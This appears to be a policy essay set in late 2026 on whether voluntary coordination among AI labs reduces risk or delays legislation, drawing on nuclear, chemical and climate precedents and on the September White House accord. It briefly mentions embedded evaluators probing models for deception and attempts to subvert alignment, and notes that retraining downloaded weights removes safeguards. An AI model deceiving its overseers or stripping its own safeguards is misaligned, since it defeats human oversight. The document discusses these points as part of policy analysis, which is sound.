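Companies sometimes hold back capabilities under their own rules. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that in early September 2026, OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would get its strongest cybersecurity abilities at first. This restraint doesn't count towards r, because OpenAI acted without any agreement with its rivals.

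### Outsiders inside the labs

Embedded evaluators are supposed to fix the scorecard's dependence on what companies choose to publish. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names two more evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, and says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. Boero (2026) notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions.

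Anthropic can still redact outside assessments, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared three weeks later and examined how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that this had happened and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR could state its broadest conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

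So readers mostly have to take METR's word for it. But METR has been willing to contradict Anthropic, its host. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, before it had staff inside the company, METR (2026) had said an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a survey with a small sample and coarse questions.

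It is hard to tell whether any of this changed what Anthropic did. The 14-day wait and the postponed training run came later in November, but Amodei had already been calling for slower progress before the evaluators arrived.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with a narrower arrangement. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, each working within an agreed scope: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their own alignment or that of their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception.

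| | Anthropic, with METR | OpenAI, with its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| What they may see | Internal tools and extensive non-public data | Whatever falls within each assessor's agreed scope |
| What they may publish | Their own conclusions, without a company veto | Their own reports; Apollo Research may also explain the limits on its work |
| What the company may refuse | Publication of any non-public information | Access outside the scope; publication of confidential information; it may also ask for delays |

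Altman had promised employee-level access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is pleased with the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI admitted them voluntarily, but says the programme does not meet Altman's commitment.

The spread of embedded evaluators is a fair test of what Amodei calls the "Race to the Top", his theory that good practices spread through something like market forces. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Embedded evaluators did spread within about two months of Anthropic's pledge, but in a weaker form.

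Neither company has announced that evaluators may stop a training run or a release. The evaluators' power comes from what they can tell the public, and the company controls much of the supporting evidence. The labs have also made no joint promise for evaluators to check.

Outside inspectors could matter a great deal if the labs wanted to slow down. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. If the two companies agreed on a delay, METR could tell each of them that the other was complying without revealing how the other's models work. METR has done something similar before. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a single assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside the companies for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). A shared inspector would not make the labs want to slow down, but it would remove the reasonable excuse that neither can check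 whether the other is complying.

### The encryption secret

Encryption on the internet relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. In the second half of 2026, AI models started to make progress on some of them. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of this mathematics while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). Both companies reported the weaknesses to the US government.

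The New York Times reported on 3 December that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the agency also asked that any further work be left to a small team coordinating closely with it. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, writes that the private talks began in the summer and that Google had reported similar but lesser progress. The labs had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. VandeHei could not establish whether all of them had paused.

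The joint statement leaves that open too. The two companies say that they have:

- restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models;
- withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries;
- begun adding safeguards to stop their models, including internal ones, from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

They also promise to move their own systems to newer encryption without the same weaknesses, and to do so in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. They do not mention the reported request, announce a pause, or offer to let anyone check the restrictions. If anything, they argue against pausing, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from finding the same things.

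Some of this restraint looks private rather than the result of state influence. Anthropic already seemed to distinguish between findings that are safe to publish and findings that aren't. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on a proposed signature scheme called HAWK and another on a weakened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. Withholding the later findings fits the usual practice of security researchers, who give people time to fix a flaw before publishing it. Nobody is known to have forced the labs to report what they had found.

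But officials then helped decide what the public would hear. On 2 December eight companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Apple and Microsoft, backed the government's guidance in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). The statement mentions close consultation with the government on what to disclose and when. It would have been odd for the labs to publish an attack three days after the NSA publicly urged organisations to change their encryption.

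The labs' own choices and government pressure both seem to have played a part, but in different decisions. The labs chose to report the weaknesses, and they and the government together kept them secret. Stopping the research would require the labs to give something up, and the only known pressure to do so came from the state. Nobody outside knows whether that pressure succeeded. Keeping the weaknesses secret was a smaller sacrifice, since the labs' own systems depend on the same encryption as everyone else's.

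The case is also a poor example of rivals restraining each other, because each lab made its own discovery and the joint statement contains no promise from one to the other. If two labs found such weaknesses independently within a few months, others probably can too. The unilateralist's curse would then apply again, because the secret would last only as long as the least careful of them kept it.

VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows their release, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He doesn't name the models or the legal authority. If he is right, some of what looked like voluntary restraint in 2026 may have been obedience to the government, and an outsider estimating r from that year's evidence would give private coordination too much credit.

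### Nuclear operators as hostages of each other

The most encouraging precedent is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The companies that ran American nuclear plants set it up in December 1979 to raise one another's standards, after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down on 28 March that year. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because the operators believed that one more serious accident at any plant could end the whole industry.

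Every American nuclear operator joined the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO sends a team to each plant roughly every two years, including experienced staff on loan from other companies. The team watches people work, writes a detailed report and gives the plant a grade from 1 to 5. INPO does not publish the grades but shares them with the other chief executives at a private meeting, so the head of a badly run plant has to face peers who know its grade.

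Reactor owners face financial pressure as well as embarrassment. The nuclear industry's mutual insurer requires its members to belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and considers INPO's grades when setting premiums. Since 1975, federal law has also required every reactor owner to help pay for a large accident at any other owner's plant.

A regulator also backs up the financial pressure. At Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, peer pressure removed top managers only after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had closed the plant. Rees describes how INPO had criticised the plant for years without much effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut it down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter to the owner's board, and the company's two top executives soon left.

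American plants became much more reliable between 1980 and 2000. The typical reactor went from about seven unexpected automatic shutdowns a year to less than one, and average output rose from 56% of capacity to 88%. INPO does not deserve all the credit, because the NRC also imposed many new requirements after Three Mile Island and operators gained experience. Both INPO and the NRC also failed to notice that acid had eaten almost all the way through part of the reactor's steel lid at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which workers there discovered in 2002.

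Two features of the nuclear industry made coordination easier than it would be in AI. An unexpected shutdown costs a nuclear operator money, so safety is often profitable, whereas a lab that delays a model loses revenue. Most nuclear operators in the 1980s were also local monopolies, so they could share everything without losing customers to each other. AI labs, by contrast, compete, and Anthropic redacted METR's evidence because it might help other developers.

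### Responsible Care

In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. In 1988 the chemical industry's main American trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Members had to follow codes that covered areas such as preventing pollution, handling chemicals safely and talking to nearby residents. For more than a decade the association required no outside inspection, and it did not expel members for breaking the codes.

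In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They studied about 3,600 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which plants must report their releases of listed chemicals. They weighted each release by its toxicity and compared each plant's releases with the amount expected for its size and industry. They then examined which companies joined and whether members improved faster than non-members.

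The companies that joined Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, tended to be larger, better known and more polluting than those that didn't. Toxic releases were falling across the industry, but members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because companies can join for the reputation and leave the work of cutting pollution to others.

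That result has limits because plants report their own releases, and non-members may have copied the programme's methods, which would hide some of its benefit. But a later study by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, using different methods, also found that membership made pollution worse.

The same two economists got a very different result for accidents. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) estimated that joining Responsible Care cut the likelihood of an accident at a plant by more than two-thirds. One plausible explanation is that an explosion hurts the company that causes it, through lost equipment, injured workers and bad headlines, while a slow leak mostly harms the neighbours. If so, an industry group that cannot impose sanctions can still help its members do what is already in their interest. AI labs might then coordinate quite well on preventing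 another embarrassing break-in, but badly on risks that stay invisible or fall on other people.

### A regulator who is already watching

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), by Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, examined when companies keep promises to police themselves. It studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Under an Environmental Protection Agency policy, companies could have their penalties reduced if they discovered and reported their own violations and committed to preventing more, but not all of them followed through.

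Plants were more likely to keep the promise when regulators were closely watching them and their competitors, and less likely when they had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with a poor record of obeying the law were much less likely to keep it than plants with a good one. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can add to ordinary enforcement but cannot replace it.

The first finding is a problem for the stopgap argument, which recommends private coordination when the government is least able to monitor companies. INPO's history partly answers this. A presidential commission severely criticised the NRC after Three Mile Island, but the NRC could still close a plant when INPO began. Private rules may therefore work even when a government regulates poorly, provided it can inspect companies and has some way to make them stop.

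The second finding suggests that how the government applies pressure matters. The June directive that took Fable 5 off the market was a sudden threat to one company. If what holds for air pollution also holds for AI, routine inspection of every lab would be more likely to produce promises that companies keep. That comparison is very uncertain, because the Clean Air Act defined what counted as a violation, while no law defines how fast AI may safely advance.

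The third finding lowers any estimate of r, because self-regulation does least for the companies that most need regulating.

### Which conditions hold for frontier AI

Putting the two industries and the air-pollution study together gives five conditions under which private rules tend to restrain anyone.

| Condition | Nuclear operators | Responsible Care, first decade | Frontier AI, December 2026 |
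|---|---|---|---|
| Few members, and few outsiders | Yes | No, many companies stayed out | Few leading labs, but important outsiders |
| Shared reputation | Yes, very strong | Yes, after Bhopal | Partly |
| Inspection | Yes, by peers and the NRC | No | Just beginning |
| Sanctions | Yes, through insurance and peers | No | No |
| Credible public threat | Yes, the NRC could close a plant | Partly, through pollution law | Partly, and unpredictable |

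It is hard to judge how much a shared reputation restrains the labs. Trout counts the damage an AI Three Mile Island would do to the industry's reputation among the labs' shared problems. The Hugging Face break-in was a small test of this. It brought OpenAI's rivals closer to OpenAI's position on pacing, as one would expect if they feared being blamed together. But the labs also promote safety as a reason to choose one of them over another, so a lab that does this, unlike a nuclear operator, may gain from a competitor's accident if the accident is not too large.

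The labs have nothing like INPO's sanctions. No insurer raises a lab's premiums when METR criticises it, and no rival can fine it for breaking a promise. When Anthropic dropped its 2023 guarantee to pause, the main consequence was criticism. The coming state fines for breaking a published framework will help a little, but they result from legislation rather than coordination among the labs.

The threat of government action against the labs is real but erratic. The government has shown that it can force a model to be withdrawn, and California is suing OpenAI. But the labs have no regulator that checks on them every week whether or not anything has gone wrong, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors do at nuclear plants. The NSA may be doing some of this in secret, but secret supervision cannot easily back up a private agreement, because each lab doesn't know what the agency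 has found at the others or demanded of them.

The nuclear comparison fails most clearly on coverage. INPO covered every commercial reactor in the country, but an AI agreement among American labs would leave out foreign developers and any American company that declined to join. Because models, unlike reactors, can be downloaded, it would also leave out everyone running a model whose weights are already public.

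Technical controls do not close this gap. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines twenty ways of monitoring, checking or limiting a model while people are using it. Commercial products already provide the technical basis for fifteen of them. But the controls work only if the company running the model cooperates and the user is not too skilled. None is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself, and anyone who can retrain a downloaded model can remove its built-in safeguards. Labs that agree not to publish the weights of their own dangerous models can still do little about weights that others publish.

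Suppose that the members of an agreement are responsible for 60% of the total risk. To push r above 0.14, they would have to cut their own risk by about a quarter. If customers and researchers moved to non-members and raised the risk from non-members by a tenth, the members would need to cut theirs by about 31%. The risk from non-members could also fall, since developers who follow the leaders learn from them and might slow down too. If the members were responsible for only 30% of the risk, they would have to cut their own by almost half even if nobody moved. Responsible Care seems to have achieved a larger reduction than that in accidents, which its members had their own reasons to prevent, but it achieved nothing comparable for pollution.

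## Research on whether voluntary rules weaken the demand for law

An agreement covering nearly every developer of frontier AI would remove more risk than one covering half of them, but it might also do more to convince people that they can manage without a law. This side effect, in which voluntary action by companies reduces or delays the demand for law, is called forestalling. Political scientists and economists have studied it for decades, mostly in environmental policy. They have shown that voluntary action can either weaken or strengthen the demand for law, but nobody has measured either effect well in a real legislature.

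### Experiments on voters, activists and officials

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz suspected that companies use modest voluntary rules to head off stricter ones from government. Their paper *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018) reports experiments on three groups that demand environmental rules: voters, activists (reached with help from the bird conservation group Audubon) and government officials.

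Each participant first rated a strict government measure, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink. The researchers then described a voluntary programme and asked about the strict measure again. They varied whether all the companies in the industry joined or only half, and how much the companies promised. In a deep programme, companies would make their plastic containers from 70% recycled material, and in a shallow one, 30%.

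Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less keen on strict regulation. The team also ran simulations, and Malhotra (2019) reports the results in a plain-language summary. With no voluntary programme, the side that wanted regulation prevailed in 68% of cases. That fell to 4% when every company joined a deep programme and to 16% when every company joined a shallow one. Programmes that only half the industry joined made little difference, even when they were deep.

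A shallow promise from the whole industry had about four-fifths of the effect of a deep one. Malhotra concludes that industry-wide greenwashing, a show of environmental virtue with little substance, may work.

It is less certain how strictly the effect depends on full participation. In the working-paper version, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017) wrote that they observed it "only when nearly all companies within an industry joined". In the published version, the effect appeared "most strongly" when all companies joined. The later wording is safer to rely on, and it leaves open the possibility that a partial agreement could also weaken the demand for law somewhat.

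This is a problem for supporters of the stopgap argument, because they need nearly every lab to join. A pause that one leading lab ignores may achieve very little, and the nuclear operators' arrangement worked partly because every operator belonged to it. As more labs join, the agreement removes more risk but also gives people more reason to think the problem is under control. The argument could still be right, because the extra safety may outweigh the lost demand for law. Keeping the agreement small would not help, because it would protect that demand mainly by leaving most of the danger in place.

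If the simulations are a fair guide, a voluntary agreement weakens the demand for law mainly because every lab signs it, and stricter terms add comparatively little to that effect. A shallow industry-wide agreement is therefore the worst option for the public, and labs that are going to sign an agreement together should make it strict.

It is unclear what voters would count as the whole AI industry. An agreement among American labs would have large gaps in coverage, but a voter who thinks only of the famous names might think the six companies behind the September White House accord are nearly the whole industry.

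In the earlier break-even example, a good law has a 50% chance of passing each year, so the average wait is 24 months. Coordination stops being worthwhile once it delays the law by about six months, which would happen if the yearly chance fell by one fifth, to 40%. In the simulations, a shallow programme with full participation cut the pro-regulation side's success by about three-quarters. Success in a simulation is not the same as the chance that Congress passes a bill, so the comparison shows only that the effect could be a good deal smaller in practice and still make coordination not worthwhile.

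People may reasonably want less law after hearing about a voluntary programme. A packaging ban does less good once most packaging is recycled, and a lawmaker with limited time might sensibly move on to something else. But people reacted almost as strongly when the companies had promised much less, which is worrying. Malhotra suggests that outside bodies should audit what companies do and tell the public. METR and the other embedded evaluators could do this for AI, provided the labs let them publish enough to show whether a promise is substantial.

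### Support for turning a company's practice into law

Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, tested the same idea and got a different answer. In two studies, they examined what happens to public support for legislation after companies adopt politically contested practices, such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs. People might want a law less because companies seem to be managing the problem, or they might want it more because the companies' decision alerts them to a problem that needs regulating.

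Dana and Nadler found that company announcements can increase support for legislation, though the effect varied with people's political orientation. They suggest that legislators could use corporate endorsements when explaining a bill to the public.

One likely reason for the disagreement is that the researchers asked about different laws. Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require the practice the companies had already adopted. Malhotra and colleagues asked about something much stricter, a ban on plastic packaging when the companies had offered recycled plastic. Both results could hold at once. A company's announcement might make people readier to write that practice into law and less interested in going beyond it. (The issues and the participants also differed, so this explanation is only a plausible guess.)

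It does fit the American state laws on AI, which required the labs to publish frameworks, as they already did, but gave officials no power to stop a release. If forestalling works this way in AI, coordination could bring a law sooner but make it weaker.

### Restraint in place of a lobbying fight

The standard economic model of forestalling comes from Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, which the *Journal of Law and Economics* published in 2000. They ask how much pollution companies would cut voluntarily if their only purpose was to avoid a law. The model has three stages:

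1. The companies choose how much to cut. They cannot go back on this choice.
2. Consumers see the cut and decide whether to push for a law. Pushing is expensive, because they must inform themselves, organise and lobby. If they go ahead, the companies lobby against them, and the outcome depends on how much each side spends.
3. The companies make and sell their products under whatever rules result.

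The companies anticipate that consumers will fight for a law only if it would be worth more to them than the fight costs. So the companies can cut just enough that the fight is no longer worth it.

As an invented example, suppose that a fight would produce a law worth 70 to consumers and cost them 30, for a net gain of 40. If the companies' own cuts didn't affect the outcome of the fight, cuts worth 40 would be enough to keep consumers from starting it.

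Under the conditions Maxwell and colleagues consider, a law adds less once companies have made voluntary cuts, but the reduction is smaller than those cuts, so the final total is higher. Suppose that every 10 units of voluntary cuts raise that total by 2. If companies voluntarily cut 50, lobbying for a law would bring the total to 80, leaving consumers with 50 after lobbying costs of 30. They already have 50 without lobbying, so they don't lobby. This still leaves them better off than if the companies had volunteered nothing, when they would have had 40. The companies gain too, because they cut 50 instead of 70 and save their own lobbying costs.

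According to the paper, when companies forestall a law in this way, consumers end up better off than if the companies had done nothing and the law had passed. This holds only if one side's lobbying has little effect on how well the other side's works.

Although the environment in the example is still dirtier than it would be under the law, consumers are better off because they avoid the cost of lobbying. Maxwell and colleagues also show that a lobbying contest tends to produce weaker rules than would be best for society, since each of many consumers leaves the lobbying to the others. Voluntary cuts can be closer to the best level than those rules, or even further from it.

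If organising is very expensive for consumers, companies face little threat of a law and make no voluntary cuts. As organising gets cheaper, companies have to offer larger cuts. If it gets too cheap, they may give up on voluntary cuts altogether, because dissuading consumers from organising would cost more than fighting them. Maxwell and colleagues therefore warn governments against automatically subsidising consumer groups.

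Companies can forestall a law in more situations by acting together than by acting separately, because a company acting separately would leave the cost of restraint to its rivals. Malhotra and colleagues' experiments also link forestalling to broad participation. In Maxwell and colleagues' economic model, however, forestalling a law this way benefits everyone, and they conclude that competition law should let industries agree on voluntary cuts.

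That conclusion depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that companies cannot reverse their cuts, as when a factory installs cleaner machinery. Anthropic withdrew its 2023 promise to pause less than three years after making it. If companies can promise cuts of 50 and deliver only 10 once their opponents stop campaigning, consumers lose both the law and most of the promised restraint. The second is that consumers correctly judge what companies are offering. Malhotra and colleagues found that participants responded much more to how many companies took part than to how much they promised, so a shallow programme might satisfy people even if it offers far less than they should accept in place of a law.

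Maxwell and colleagues tested part of the model on American data about 17 toxic chemicals whose release was not regulated at the time. Releases fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992. States where more people belonged to the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council, two large conservation groups, had lower releases per dollar of industrial output. The researchers treated membership as a sign of how likely a law was, and used a statistical method that allowed for the possibility that pollution affects how many people join.

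The government had also begun publishing each plant's releases, which made it easier for campaigners to find out whom to blame. Maxwell and colleagues cite an earlier finding that the stock market value of companies named in the data fell by $4.1 million on the day the data were first published. They could not prove that publication caused the cuts in releases, because nobody had collected the figures before 1987.

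This evidence suggests that companies restrain themselves when they fear a law, but it does not test the other half of the theory, that their restraint then keeps the law away. The first half still matters for a stopgap. If the labs' restraint depends partly on fear of legislation, an agreement that convinced everybody no law was coming would remove one of their reasons to keep it. Short and Toffel's air-pollution study similarly found that plants kept their promises better when regulators were watching. On this reasoning, the new state disclosure laws might strengthen private restraint by giving campaigners information they can use.

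### A regulator who waits

In *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, Egorov and Harstad (2017) use a model that plays out over time, in which a company can regulate itself, activists can boycott it, and a regulator may step in. They find that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delay.

Writing and enforcing a rule is expensive, so a regulator who thinks a company may soon act on its own is tempted to wait. The company is also tempted to wait, because restraint costs money and the regulator may not act for some time. The harm may then continue while both wait.

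Without an active regulator, companies restrain themselves to prevent or end boycotts, and activists benefit overall from their contest with companies. When the regulator is active, companies restrain themselves to keep public rules away, and they benefit from the contest at the activists' expense. Egorov and Harstad think this fits the difference between the United States, which has more activism and self-regulation, and Europe, which has more public regulation.

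Applied to AI, the model partly supports both sides of the stopgap debate. If supporters are right that no capable regulator is yet at work, private restraint can benefit people who want safety. But once Congress or an agency is ready to act, the same agreement may help the companies instead, so the model supports an early end date. It also suggests that the usual benefit of self-regulation, which is that an agency saves on staff, matters little here. Those savings are tiny compared with even a small chance of a catastrophe, and a delay could be very harmful.

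The comparison is loose, since boycotts have not been the main pressure on AI labs. The labs acted after the Hugging Face break-in, a letter from their own employees and direct requests from the government.

### The German climate declaration

German industry made this bargain with its government in the 1990s. The Federation of German Industries issued a declaration on climate protection in 1995 and expanded it in 1996. According to Kleemann, the federation and 19 trade associations said they would make special efforts to cut their specific carbon dioxide emissions, meaning emissions per unit of output, by 20% between 1990 and 2005. An industry could therefore keep the promise and still emit more in total if it grew.

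Participation was broad. According to the European Environment Agency, the 19 associations represented about 80% of industrial energy use and over 99% of public electricity production. The agency lists no sanctions except public pressure, and gives the legal basis as none, a gentlemen's agreement that was "morally" binding. (Trump used the same phrase for the White House accord three decades later.)

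In the *Joint Statement by Keidanren / BDI* (1995), the Japanese and German industry federations argued that an energy tax would do harm far out of proportion to its ecological benefits, and asked for voluntary agreements instead. Böhringer and Rutherford write that campaigns for such agreements led several rich countries to suspend plans for carbon dioxide taxes and other regulation. German officials, however, kept a tax under discussion as a threat against companies that failed to take part.

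Kübler (1998), in *German Industry's Declaration on Climate Protection*, compared the 1996 version of the declaration with the statistics and found that industry had already met most of its commitments for 2005 in 1994 and 1995, before signing. The closure of inefficient East German factories after reunification probably helped. By Kübler's figures, the declaration required little that was not already happening, so r in the break-even condition would be close to zero. The economists Kohlhaas, Praetorius and Ziesing (1995), in *German Industry's Voluntary Commitment to reduce CO2 Emissions*, had already called the original declaration no substitute for an active climate policy.

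Germany began an ecological tax reform in 1999, after voters replaced the government that had accepted the declaration, but the voluntary agreement remained in place. In November 2000, the government and industry agreed on tougher targets, including a 28% cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2005. In return, according to the International Energy Agency's *Agreement with Industry on CO2 Emissions Cuts*, the government would postpone regulatory measures and take industry's contribution into account in the tax.

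Germany had no national ecological tax for about four years after the declaration, and the voluntary deal then influenced how the eventual tax treated industry. The declaration does not account for all of the delay. The European Commission had proposed a Europe-wide tax on energy and carbon in 1992, but it failed because it needed every member state's agreement. A German government that disliked energy taxes might also have found another excuse to delay one.

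The German case resembles the shallow, industry-wide programme in Malhotra and colleagues' experiments. Such programmes are hard to criticise at the time because, as in Germany in 1995, an outsider cannot easily tell a real sacrifice from a forecast of what industry would do anyway. The same problem arises when an AI lab promises to run model tests it already runs.

### From pollution to frontier AI

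Nobody seems to have published an experiment on whether voluntary AI commitments weaken support for AI law, so the evidence has to come from other fields. In *Private regulation, public policy, and the perils of adverse ontological selection*, Grabs, Auld and Cashore identify five schools of research on private regulation that draw widely different conclusions from the same evidence, partly because some study how actors behave at one moment and others study how institutions develop over decades. An experiment that questions people twice in one survey, for example, cannot show whether they will change their minds after companies have broken their promises for two years.

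A late pollution law also usually just prolongs a familiar problem, while a late AI law could allow a catastrophe that no later law can repair. People who understand this might refuse to settle for voluntary promises. In the economic model, someone who thinks a law is worth a thousand times the cost of lobbying for it is very hard to dissuade with voluntary measures. But each person still has a reason to leave the lobbying to others, and many voters do not believe the danger is that large. Voters can also see dirty water but not a dangerous capability inside a lab, which would make a reassuring promise about AI more persuasive.

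If voluntary rules do weaken the demand for law, an accident could quickly restore it. The US nuclear regulator imposed many new requirements in response to the Three Mile Island accident, and a serious AI disaster would probably end public patience with self-regulation. But a law passed in response would come too late for people who want it in place before a disaster.

Another difference is that some AI companies ask for regulation. In the model by Maxwell and colleagues, companies restrain themselves to avoid a law and always lobby for less of it, but Amodei has asked for a binding law. Dana and Nadler mention a theory by the economist Vincenzo Denicolò that fits this better, in which a company may go beyond what the law requires to trigger tougher rules that will cost its rivals more. On that theory, voluntary action increases the demand for law, though for a reason that Sacks and other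 critics would call regulatory capture.

What the companies tell people probably matters a good deal. Saying "We have agreed on this, and Congress should now make it compulsory" may have the opposite effect on the demand for law from saying only "We have agreed on this". A company that wants to avoid forestalling legislation can choose the first message, but a joint agreement will also include companies that prefer the second.

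Finally, most American adults already want the government to regulate AI safety, so voluntary rules could lower public support in surveys by several points without changing how Congress votes. The result for officials therefore matters more than the result for voters. If a private agreement makes the few people who control the legislative calendar slightly less willing to schedule a vote, it could delay a law that most of the public still wants.

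An experiment on AI would be cheap to run. Researchers could ask voters and legislative staff how strongly they support a law that lets the government block dangerous models, tell some of them that half of the leading labs have signed an agreement and others that all have, and then ask again. For some participants, the agreement would be a promise to publish test results, and for others, a promise to hold back any model that fails. The researchers should also ask about a law that merely makes the agreement compulsory, to check whether voluntary rules raise support for a weak law while lowering it for a strong one. Half of the participants could also read that the labs were asking Congress to act.

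## The White House accord of September 2026 and the bills before Congress

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House, and a single senator stopped a bill that would have set compulsory standards. Nobody has run an experiment on whether voluntary commitments forestall AI regulation, but that day's events came fairly close to a real test. The accord almost certainly did not cause the senator to stop the bill. What the Speaker of the House told reporters that afternoon fits the critics' worry about forestalling much better than the senator's action does.

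### Four layers of control

The accord is a one-page document called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump signed it, along with Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company promises four layers of control and audit:

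1. It monitors what its models can do, and how well they are aligned, during both training and deployment. The controls cover areas such as cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and must keep models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work as intended and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same thing.
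4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees all this and receives the reports.

Public companies check their accounts in a similar way, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and an audit committee, but the law requires them to. A company that signed the accord and never hired an evaluator would face no penalty, and because the accord sets no deadline, nobody could say when the company had broken its promise. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the agreement, along with a committee of about ten people, but neither is among the four layers.

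The White House commitments of 2023 focused on checks before release. The accord improves on them by also covering training in its first layer, which would have applied to the Hugging Face break-in. But the companies in 2023 at least promised to share information about risks with each other, and they planned for regulation to take over, which the accord does not. The accord also involves very little coordination, since each company is responsible for its own technology and none agrees to wait for the others or to use a common test.

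That makes it hard to put r, the share of risk that coordination removes, much above zero. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. The most likely gain is at a company such as xAI, which never signed the 2023 commitments. Suppose the accord removes 2% of the risk. With the other example numbers from the break-even condition, and no chance of a weaker law, the gain over 24 months is 0.02 × 24 = 0.48 units. Each month of delay loses 0.7 − 0.02 = 0.68 units. The accord would then do more harm than good if it delayed a good law by more than about three weeks.

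### A start, or the answer

The accord's only mention of law is a sentence stating that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps", which people can sign whether or not they want a law.

Those involved described the accord differently. Basu reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks treated the job as done. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, quotes Zuckerberg using almost the same words as Amodei, and adds that the pact is a stopgap for federal legislation that Trump continues to oppose. Amodei also told reporters that the mechanism for addressing the risks was "still under discussion". If he was right, the companies had agreed on very little.

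Speaker Johnson came closest to using the accord as the critics feared. Roll Call reports that, instead of saying what he wanted in a law, he praised the industry's "statement of principles" and its layers of internal and external review. He did so hours after Trump had promised never to "stifle" the technology. Johnson also had other reasons to hold back, telling reporters that fast progress had made a House task force's recommendations obsolete and that consensus was hard to reach.

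Even the wording about codifying the accord should worry critics a little, because "these steps" refers to the four layers. If Congress took the sentence literally, it would require companies to have controls and auditors without deciding how safe a model has to be.

### The case that voluntary rules are enough

There is a serious argument for Sacks's reading. Its supporters think voluntary rules may be better than a law, and might stay better, whereas in the stopgap argument such rules only fill the time before a law.

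The most obvious advantage of industry coordination is speed. Companies can change their practices within days, whereas Illinois will not require outside audits until January 2028, eighteen months after the governor signed its law. The accord came about ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. It also deals directly with models that hack other people's systems, which the state reporting rules might miss.

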